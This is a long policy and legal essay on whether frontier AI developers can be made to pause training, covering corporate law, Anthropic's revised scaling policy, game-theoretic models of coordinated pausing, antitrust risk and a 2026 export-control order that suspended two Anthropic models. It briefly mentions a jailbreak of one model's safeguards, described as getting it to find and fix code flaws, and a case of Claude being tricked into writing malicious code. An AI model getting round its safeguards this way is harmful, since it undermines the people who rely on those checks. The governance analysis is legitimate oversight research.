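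The law does not specify how much weight each interest should get. Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation statute, directors have done their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board could give up a year's profit to avoid a serious danger with little legal risk. With strong evidence of a catastrophe, it could probably give up much more. But another board with the same evidence could weigh the interests differently and continue training with just as little legal risk.

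The public benefit form allows directors to pause development but does very little to make them do so. The people whom an AI disaster would harm cannot sue to make the board balance competing interests differently. Delaware gives that right only to shareholders with more than a minimum holding, and a pause would cost them money.

Even at ordinary corporations like Google and Meta, boards have some freedom to pause development. Judges rarely second-guess a business decision made in good faith, and directors could defend a pause as protecting the company from ruinous liability.

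### What the staff can reverse

A board's right to stop work is of little use if the staff leave. OpenAI's directors learned this in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman, saying he had lost their confidence. Under the company's unusual structure, they had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts what followed. Microsoft, the main investor, pressed for Altman's return, as did venture capitalists and OpenAI's own employees, who held valuable equity. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and two of the directors who had removed him resigned.

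This is the best evidence that AI researchers can have a veto without having a formal one. A company is worth very little if all its staff have left for a competitor, whatever commitments to humanity are in its charter.

This episode is poor evidence about pauses, however, because nobody had proposed to stop training. The employees were defending a chief executive they liked and shares they hoped to sell. It is unclear which mattered more to them, or whether they would have won without the support of Microsoft and the other investors. They could also expect to continue the same work at Microsoft, which had the chips and the money. Their threat to leave would have been much weaker if every developer had stopped at once.

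Employees can also push in the other direction, as researchers did when their concerns held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Resigning has been less effective. Jan Leike, one of two safety leaders who left OpenAI in May 2024, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and then joined Anthropic. Altman conceded that the company had a lot more to do, but OpenAI kept releasing models.

During OpenAI's 2023 board crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured anxious investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Anthropic's structure is different, as he said, but its engineers could still threaten to resign if the Long-Term Benefit Trust installed directors who ordered an unpopular pause. Some of those engineers would now also have votes.

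### A promise to stop

Some companies have tried to settle the question in advance by voluntarily publishing the conditions under which they would hold back. Anthropic was the first, with its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The company said it would test each model for dangerous abilities and would not release one that was too risky until it had adequate safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published such policies.

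Anthropic has rewritten its policy several times. The 2023 version sorted models into safety levels, and the company promised to define level 4 before its models reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that level 4 still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that had been part of the promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF but had not flagged it in its main list of revisions. Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny.

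Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause in February 2026. It had previously said it would stop developing more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3 of the policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate history*, imagines how the policy would work in a crisis. It quotes the new wording, which requires Anthropic to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it has used up its lead.

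According to Semafor's headline, the motive was to avoid slowing development. Amodei's November essay explains the reasoning more fully. He thinks a careful company at the frontier improves the whole industry, because competitors copy the practices that win it staff and customers, and that it has more influence when it leads. He argues that if it stopped alone while others were level with it, it would lose that influence and someone else would soon build the dangerous model anyway. He weakens the argument slightly in a footnote, where he says a company that is not in front can still improve the industry to some extent.

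The change leaves very little of the pledge, although the title of the newsletter Transformer's article on it, *The end of voluntary pauses*, was wrong as a prediction for 2026. The LessWrong post's example is a lead of two months, which is realistic given how close together the American companies are. The duty to delay would then expire after two months even if the danger remained. If a rival were level, there would be no duty at all. The policy therefore requires least of Anthropic when the race is closest, which is also when a company is most tempted to neglect safety.

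Statements of reluctance to slow down have not lasted any better than the pledge. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not otherwise slow down by itself. About five weeks later, Anthropic announced the delay to its next pretraining run, which Amodei described as one of several voluntary and unilateral steps. He could take these steps because he and the other founders wanted to. Different leaders, or the same ones under more pressure, could choose differently.

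A promise that a company can revise still has some value, because anyone who compares the old text with the new can see a retreat, and employees can quote the promise to their managers. But the company is most likely to revise it when it becomes hard to keep, which is also when outsiders would be relying on it most. Amodei says that he will extend the present delay if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. Under the current arrangements, he and his board decide whether Anthropic is satisfied.

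## Why agreement between companies is hard to reach and may be unlawful

A company can pause alone immediately, but its rivals would carry on. In June 2026, Anthropic offered to pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The offer commits the company to very little, because Anthropic said only what it expected to do. The conditions would also be hard to meet, since well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes.

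Even if all five American developers sincerely agreed with Anthropic, each would have to guess what the other four would do.

### How much trust a pause needs

In the simplest case, two developers must each choose to pause or keep racing without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them, on an arbitrary scale.

| | The other pauses | The other races |
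|---|---|---|
| This developer pauses | 4 | 0 |
| This developer races | 3 | 2 |

Suppose two developers must each choose whether to pause or race. Each values the outcome at 4 if both pause, 3 if only the other pauses, 2 if both race, and 0 if it pauses alone. If the other developer pauses with probability p, pausing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is better only if p is above two thirds. A developer that thinks its rival is 60% likely to pause should therefore race, even though it would prefer that they both paused.

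If there are five developers, each has four rivals. If one racing rival is enough to spoil the pause, and each rival is independently 90% likely to pause, the chance that all four pause is 0.9^4, or about 66%. That is just short of the two thirds needed to make pausing the better choice, so all five race, although each thinks any given rival will very probably pause. If each developer thought its rivals were 91% likely to pause, pausing would be the better choice.

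But racing alone may be worth more than 3, because a company with the frontier to itself could take its rivals' customers and keep them. If racing alone is worth 5, racing is worth 2 + 3p on average, which is more than the 4p from pausing, whatever p is. A developer then does better by racing even if it is certain that everybody else will pause. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. They call the version where racing alone is worth 3 a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

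Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. That is also true of the stag hunt, a less gloomy game. The two games differ in what a developer would do if it knew that the others had stopped. Anthropic says it would stop too, which fits the stag hunt. But Favaro and Clark also write that the incentive to defect quietly is "enormous", because whoever continues could inherit the lead, which fits the prisoner's dilemma.

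Both descriptions can be right, depending on whether developers would notice a rival training during the pause. A developer that was caught would keep its advantage only until its rivals restarted, but one that hid a training run for a year might win the whole market.

Verification can therefore turn the game back into a stag hunt by lowering the expected value of racing alone. Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 if nobody finds out, but only 2 if the others discover it and resume. If they have a two-in-three chance of discovering it, racing alone is worth only 3 on average. Early warning also protects the companies that pause, since they can restart before they have lost much. If that raised the value of pausing alone from 0 to 1, p would have to exceed only one half, and the five developers who were each 90% confident in each of the others would all pause.

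A promise to pause is a poor substitute for verification. Even in the stag hunt, a developer that intends to race does better if its rival pauses (a payoff of 3 instead of 2), so it has a reason to promise a pause it will not join. Anthropic thinks verification will be hard, because training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos, and governments took decades to build the inspections and trust behind nuclear treaties.

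### What the companies agreed to in September

The three-step plan that Amodei published on 12 September 2026 can be read as an attempt to change this game. He calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any commitment to pacing verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators station inside banks. The evaluators would examine the training process as well as finished models, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.

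Amodei's second step is an agreement among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies thinking of joining such an agreement, the law firm Holland & Knight says the limits might cover the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. The companies might also agree on checkpoints. A model that could break into software at a certain rate, for example, would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer trained it further. Amodei admitted that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible. He does not insist on taking the steps in order. He hopes to gain a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

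Amodei's rivals responded to his essay within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. Musk posted "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed at 12:30. At 7 p.m. Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Berkowitz says Musk had not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the 2023 letter. His record since then is a reason not to infer much from his post.

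Altman made the day's only new commitment, to give independent evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI. Nobody accepted a limit on training. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt.

Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. Three days later he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. This broke no promise, because Hassabis had endorsed a direction without giving a date or a limit. But a rival trying to estimate p would have learned more from the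 launch than from the post.

### Whether one holdout defeats a pause

The calculation for five developers assumed, probably too pessimistically, that a single holdout makes pausing worthless. If each developer's next training run has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10% if all five go ahead and 2% if four pause. Even if the holdout is careless and its run has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the pause by the other four reduces the total risk from about 17% to 10%.

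A partial pause could make a company that kept going more dangerous. Customers and engineers might move to it, which would help it pay for larger training runs. Favaro and Clark warn that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. But a company with no close competitors behind it has less reason to skip safety tests. The industry has never paused together, so there is no direct evidence about which effect would be larger.

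How much the holdout weakens a pause depends on how far behind it starts. If it is two months behind and keeps up its pace, it catches up after two months, and from then on the pause no longer delays the world's most capable model. The others could safely ignore a holdout two years behind during a six-month pause. Amodei applies the same reasoning to China when he says that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies' lead.

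A voluntary pause needs the consent only of the developers that could catch up before it ends, and the longer it lasts, the more of them there are. The leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, so a refusal by any one of them would limit the others to a short pause.

Amodei would deal with holdouts through regulation. In his essay, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, he calls rules for all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing because they cover "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The article argues that such rules would create a cartel of large incumbents.

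### When competitors agree to produce less

The obvious way out of a stag hunt is a contract, but a contract among AI developers to pause might be illegal in the United States. It would take effect only once every developer had signed, an inspector would check for cheating, and cheats would pay a penalty.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 antitrust statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, so the courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. They usually judge an agreement under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means the companies lose once a plaintiff proves they made one, whatever their reasons. The standard example is price-fixing, but agreements between competitors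 to limit output also fall into this category.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court could easily see a coordinated pause as an agreement to limit output, since the companies would be promising not to develop or release products. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), where the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such limits outright because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

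The case leaves slightly more room for agreements than the quotation suggests. The NCAA, which runs American college sport, had restricted how many football games its members could show on television. The Court still applied the rule of reason, because colleges cannot put on a football season without agreeing on some things, but the NCAA lost. AI developers would struggle to use that exception, since none of them needs the others' cooperation to build a model.

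The rule of reason might not protect them either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on members competing on price for contracts by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In the Court's view, Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so an industry could not defend a restraint by saying that competition was too dangerous in its case. Companies that agreed to pause because competing was unsafe would be making nearly the same argument.

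Companies could argue that safety benefits competition, for example because customers want reliable models and a pause would improve them. That argument would leave out most of what worries people about frontier AI, because most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient for that reason, particularly if test results triggered the pause and somebody monitored it. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and the risk of paying triple damages.

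On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of paying users nationwide. They say the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced what subscribers get for their money. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This argument applies the reasoning of *Professional Engineers* to AI.

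The plaintiffs object to companies acting together to slow down, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes them as calling a "shortcut". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that they accept that any company may slow down for safety reasons and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They trace the alleged agreement to July, when staff at several laboratories signed a statement saying that competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing by itself.

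On the public evidence, the suit looks weak. Three executives praising a rival's essay is much weaker evidence than a deal with terms, and the companies kept releasing models. The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that they lost anything. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a case in which consumers said that Google's default-search agreements had held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search would otherwise have been available. Claude subscribers would similarly need evidence that they had missed out on a better model. A signed pause agreement with dates and thresholds would give future plaintiffs a much stronger case.

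### Four ways to arrange a pause

The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out the most detailed scheme. It makes the pause depend on a test, unlike the 2023 open letter, which asked for a pause on a particular date.

Developers test each frontier model for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, delays scheduled training runs, and does not release it. The developer also restricts access to similar models that customers already use and stops publishing related research. The other developers hear of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, finds out why it failed, and tries to make it safer. Work resumes when the model meets safety thresholds.

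Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause and how similar other models must be for the pause to cover them. The companies would probably argue most about these points. A developer would be agreeing to stop work if somebody else's model failed a test. One failure could stop the whole industry if "similar" meant any model of comparable size, but it might stop no other developer if the word meant the same design and training data.

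Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. In the first, developers pause voluntarily because of public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust risk here, because section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement and each company is deciding for itself. The pauses of 2026 were of this kind. The drawback is that each company still has to guess what its rivals will do.

In the second version, the developers sign an agreement to pause under stated conditions. This would give them a reason to trust each other, but Felstead thinks it significantly raises the legal risk because a court might treat the agreement as a plain output limit and find it illegal per se.

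In the third version, each developer signs its own contract with the same auditor, which tests all their models and tells the other developers when a model fails. Alaga and Schuett hope that a third party could avoid some of the antitrust problems. Felstead agrees that this version is easier to defend, but points out that one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output.

A recent dispute about hotel prices suggests that using a go-between may not protect companies from antitrust claims. Casino-hotels in Atlantic City set room rates with the same software, and each allegedly knew that its competitors were also giving the software company private data. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed a price-fixing claim against them to proceed in July 2026, according to The Legal 500. A year earlier, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had rejected a similar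 claim about hotels in Las Vegas. A shared auditor would play roughly the same role as the software company, although it would pass on test results rather than prices.

The fourth version makes testing and pausing a legal requirement, so the developers do not have to agree with each other at all.

Felstead notes that firm commitments, a duty to notify the other companies, verification and penalties for cheating would make an agreed pause more likely to hold, but would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement and what its terms were. In the stag hunt, these features would raise p above two thirds. The law therefore discourages companies from building the trust that a voluntary pause depends on.

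### Whether the companies need an exemption

Amodei has asked the government for help with this. CBS News quotes him as wanting a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which officials would not need to attend. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

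Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies. He said of the AI industry's request for an antitrust exemption that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out new competitors. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar suspicion among lawmakers and smaller technology companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and say that companies can hold safety talks without an exemption.

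Several antitrust lawyers agree that existing law leaves room for such talks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says that developers can do more safety work together than the argument over a waiver implies. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, as saying that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. The two agencies set a precedent in a 2014 policy statement, which told companies that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to be an antitrust problem.

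These critics are persuasive about sharing information. If Anthropic tells Google how somebody tricked Claude into writing malicious code, neither company has agreed to sell less. But Mondaq also notes that talks about release dates, spending on training or the pace of development are much closer to being unlawful. So even if companies can already cooperate on safety, that doesn't show that they can agree to pause.

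Altman's answer to the waiver request has the same limitation. He said that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but did not need to wait for "an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*, one example he gave was that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to increase capability significantly. Antitrust law doesn't prevent this because OpenAI can write a safety case without consulting anyone, but it could be an obstacle to a promise to stop training if Google does.

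The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have often passed off anticompetitive standards as safety measures. Another cited *Professional Engineers* and said that weighing safety against competition was beyond the agencies' remit and expertise. A third thought the best policy was to regulate the developers in advance. The answers are short and anonymous, so they are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of professional opinion.

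Antitrust guidance has been slow to arrive. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. They opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and took comments until May. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that they were still working on the update at the beginning of July, and aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* noted that they had issued no replacement. In September Stanley Woodward, then head of the antitrust division, said that existing law could accommodate safety work and that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting. Bloomberg reported that the department was considering guidance on AI safety. In mid-November the Chamber's panel was still asking for such guidance.

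In the meantime, a developer can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The letter would reduce the legal risk but not remove it, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue, and judges may find the agencies' views persuasive but do not have to follow them. An American waiver also would not protect the companies abroad. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that they would have nobody to ask for a waiver in Europe.

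The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives some protection to competitors who do research together. Courts judge such joint ventures under the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the government within 90 days of signing its agreement faces ordinary damages instead of triple damages. The law firm Holland & Knight says the Act only partly protects pacing agreements. The Act would suit a joint alignment laboratory much better than a promise by each company to stop its own training.

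### Why a legal duty would be different

Most of this difficulty would disappear if Congress required every developer to stop at a specified level of capability. Section 1 applies to agreements, and a company that stopped because a statute required it to would be obeying the law, whatever its competitors did. Felstead thinks nobody could plausibly call that a conspiracy. An exemption would leave the companies to decide together when to stop and would excuse them for doing so. A statutory duty would not depend on an agreement, which should also make the pause easier to defend in Europe, where competition law likewise applies to coordination between companies.

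The developers could campaign for the statute together. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, competitors who jointly lobby for a law do not violate the Sherman Act, even if the law would reduce competition.

A legal duty to pause would also change the game. In the version where racing alone is worth 5 and racing is always the better choice, an expected penalty of 3 for racing would lower the value of racing alone to 2 and of racing together to −1. Pausing would then be better whatever the others did, so no developer would have to trust another. The expected penalty is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a large fine would have no effect if nobody enforced it.

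AI developers who all agree in writing to pause may be breaking antitrust law. An order from Congress to pause would protect them from an antitrust suit as long as they comply. For agreements between companies, the claim that a pause legally requires the developers' consent is therefore nearly the opposite of the truth.

The statute would have this effect only if it were specific. If it told companies to stop whenever the industry judged a model too dangerous, they would have to meet to make that judgement, and plaintiffs could ask what else they had discussed. The same problem would arise if the law required a three-month pause and the companies privately agreed to make it six. Felstead thinks action by Congress would be the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

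## What governments and courts can order without the developers' agreement

A law ordering every developer to stop would avoid the antitrust problem, but Congress has not passed one. The US government has nevertheless forced one developer to withdraw its best models, and campaigners and state governments have asked judges to halt development itself. One valid order to stop would refute the claim that the law requires developers' consent. So far, officials have stopped the use of finished models but have not stopped a training run.

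### Nineteen days without Fable

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, about two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 was on general sale with safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to a smaller group of customers. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Lutnick wrote, without explaining why, that Anthropic now needed a licence to give either version to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties.

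The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

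Officials had apparently asked for Anthropic's agreement first. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, gives the government's version as told by David Sacks. By that account, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, showed officials a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports a similar account from an unnamed official, who said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

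Anthropic complied, although it thought the danger was trivial. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that nobody could release a new model if the government held everyone to this standard. If Sacks is right about the earlier request, the government had asked for Anthropic's consent, and Anthropic's refusal did not prevent the directive.

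Two weeks later, Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes him as saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable, though American law did not require anyone's approval.

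### Whether the order was lawful

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it, which govern what American companies may send abroad. They let the Commerce Department send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has often used these letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. It had never before used one to cover all foreigners.

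The letter cited two provisions, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other applies when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Military intelligence use is a reasonable worry for a model that can find unknown flaws in software, but it does not explain why a Canadian programmer needed a licence.

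It is unclear whether anyone exported anything, because Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet while the weights stay on its servers. According to Mondaq, the Commerce Department concluded in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests the House did not think the department already had that power.

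The government could reply that access to a model can amount to access to the technology, because a rival can train a copy on the model's answers to a vast number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Under the export rules, showing a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer runs, does not count as an export, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying Fable should be treated differently.

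Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and he thinks a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. If they do, the government could restrict dangerous answers. But it could justify cutting off all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to block those answers, which the two sides disputed.

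No judge settled any of this. The challenge came from Legion, a small company that makes software for lawyers and employs programmers in Canada, rather than from Anthropic. Legion sued on 23 June, saying that losing Fable threatened its survival (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It dropped the case after Lutnick lifted the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

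Even a longer ban would have been difficult to fight. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies, so a company would have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Wilfully breaking the export rules can mean up to 20 years in prison, so a developer that thinks an order is unlawful has a strong reason to obey it before challenging it. The government can use a doubtful power for several weeks before any court rules on it, which may be long enough for a short pause.

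The department did not need much agreement inside the government either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, said the order had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it, S&P Global (2026) reported.

### Why the order did not reach training

Lutnick restricted who could access two finished models, but he did not tell Anthropic to stop making new ones. Its American staff could lawfully have continued a training run throughout the 19 days and used Mythos to help them.

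Export law could slow training indirectly. The argument over remote access does not apply to engineers who handle a model's weights, because they have access to the technology itself. If the government required a licence for every foreign employee who worked on a new model, developers would lose many of their researchers. Rozenshtein points out that this could exclude the people needed to fix a dangerous model. But citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign under these rules, so a developer with enough of them could continue without a licence, though more slowly.

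The department could also replace private letters with a published rule. Mondaq suggests defining a technical threshold and placing every model above it in a temporary export category. This would treat the developers alike and give them some warning. But it would still control only transfers to foreigners, so it would not apply to an American company training a model in Texas for its own use.

### When the government only asks

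On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* quotes Altman as saying that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and said this degree of government involvement should not become permanent.

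The request was more forceful than it sounds. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that Altman told his staff the government would approve access customer by customer. Lutnick phoned Altman to warn him against going ahead until more agencies had signed off. OpenAI could have refused, but Anthropic had just lost two models after reportedly refusing a similar request. Simmons would probably hesitate to call OpenAI's agreement consent.

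The government had presented its role in new releases as voluntary. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) reports that the order gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which developers would consult them before releasing a frontier model. Developers would give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners received the model. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft had allowed 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14.

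Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) points out that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or advance clearance for developing or distributing AI models. Ten days after the order, Lutnick demanded a licence. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that he had imposed the regime the order rejected, only three days after Fable's launch. That is a fair criticism of the policy, but there was no legal contradiction, because a president's statement that his own order creates no licensing power does not remove the powers that Congress gave the Commerce Department in 2018.

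Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps an angry telephone call. In June, a call was enough to influence a release.

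### Emergency powers

The best-known emergency statute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use to impose sanctions. It covers some things that export rules may not, including certain cloud services that American companies sell to Russia. However, it applies to dealings with a foreign interest, and a company can train a model in the United States without one. Congress also barred presidents from using the Act to control "informational materials". Harvard Law Review suggests that Fable's answers might count as such materials, and concludes that the Act would have been an even weaker legal basis for the June order than the one Lutnick chose.

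In 2023, President Biden used another statute, the Defense Production Act, to make developers tell the government about their largest training runs. Trump revoked the requirement in January 2025. Biden's order is the closest any president has come to regulating training itself, but it only required companies to report information. Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to increase production of weapons and materials, so it would be an odd basis for ordering a company not to train a model.

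In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman, who had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, could not do so without authority from Congress. A president who ordered a halt to AI training because it was dangerous, without a suitable statute, would face the same objection, probably in a stronger form. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court said that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic and political significance. Using an export law to stop work inside the United States would clearly be open to challenge on that ground.

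### What the European Commission can withdraw

The European Union's AI Act includes rules written for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against developers since August 2026. Under Article 93, the Commission may "request" that a developer reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts.

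The European Commission can stop a release over a developer's objection, but only in Europe. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. If Google trained a dangerous model in Iowa and used it only for its own research, the Commission would have little basis for intervening. It can influence training indirectly, because developers want European customers and might abandon a model they could not sell there. But a developer mainly interested in using a model to build the next one could do without those sales for a while.

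### A kill switch for models in use

In July 2026 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that would give the US government clearer power over models in use. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut their models down. After a serious incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a developer to use that ability, but would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

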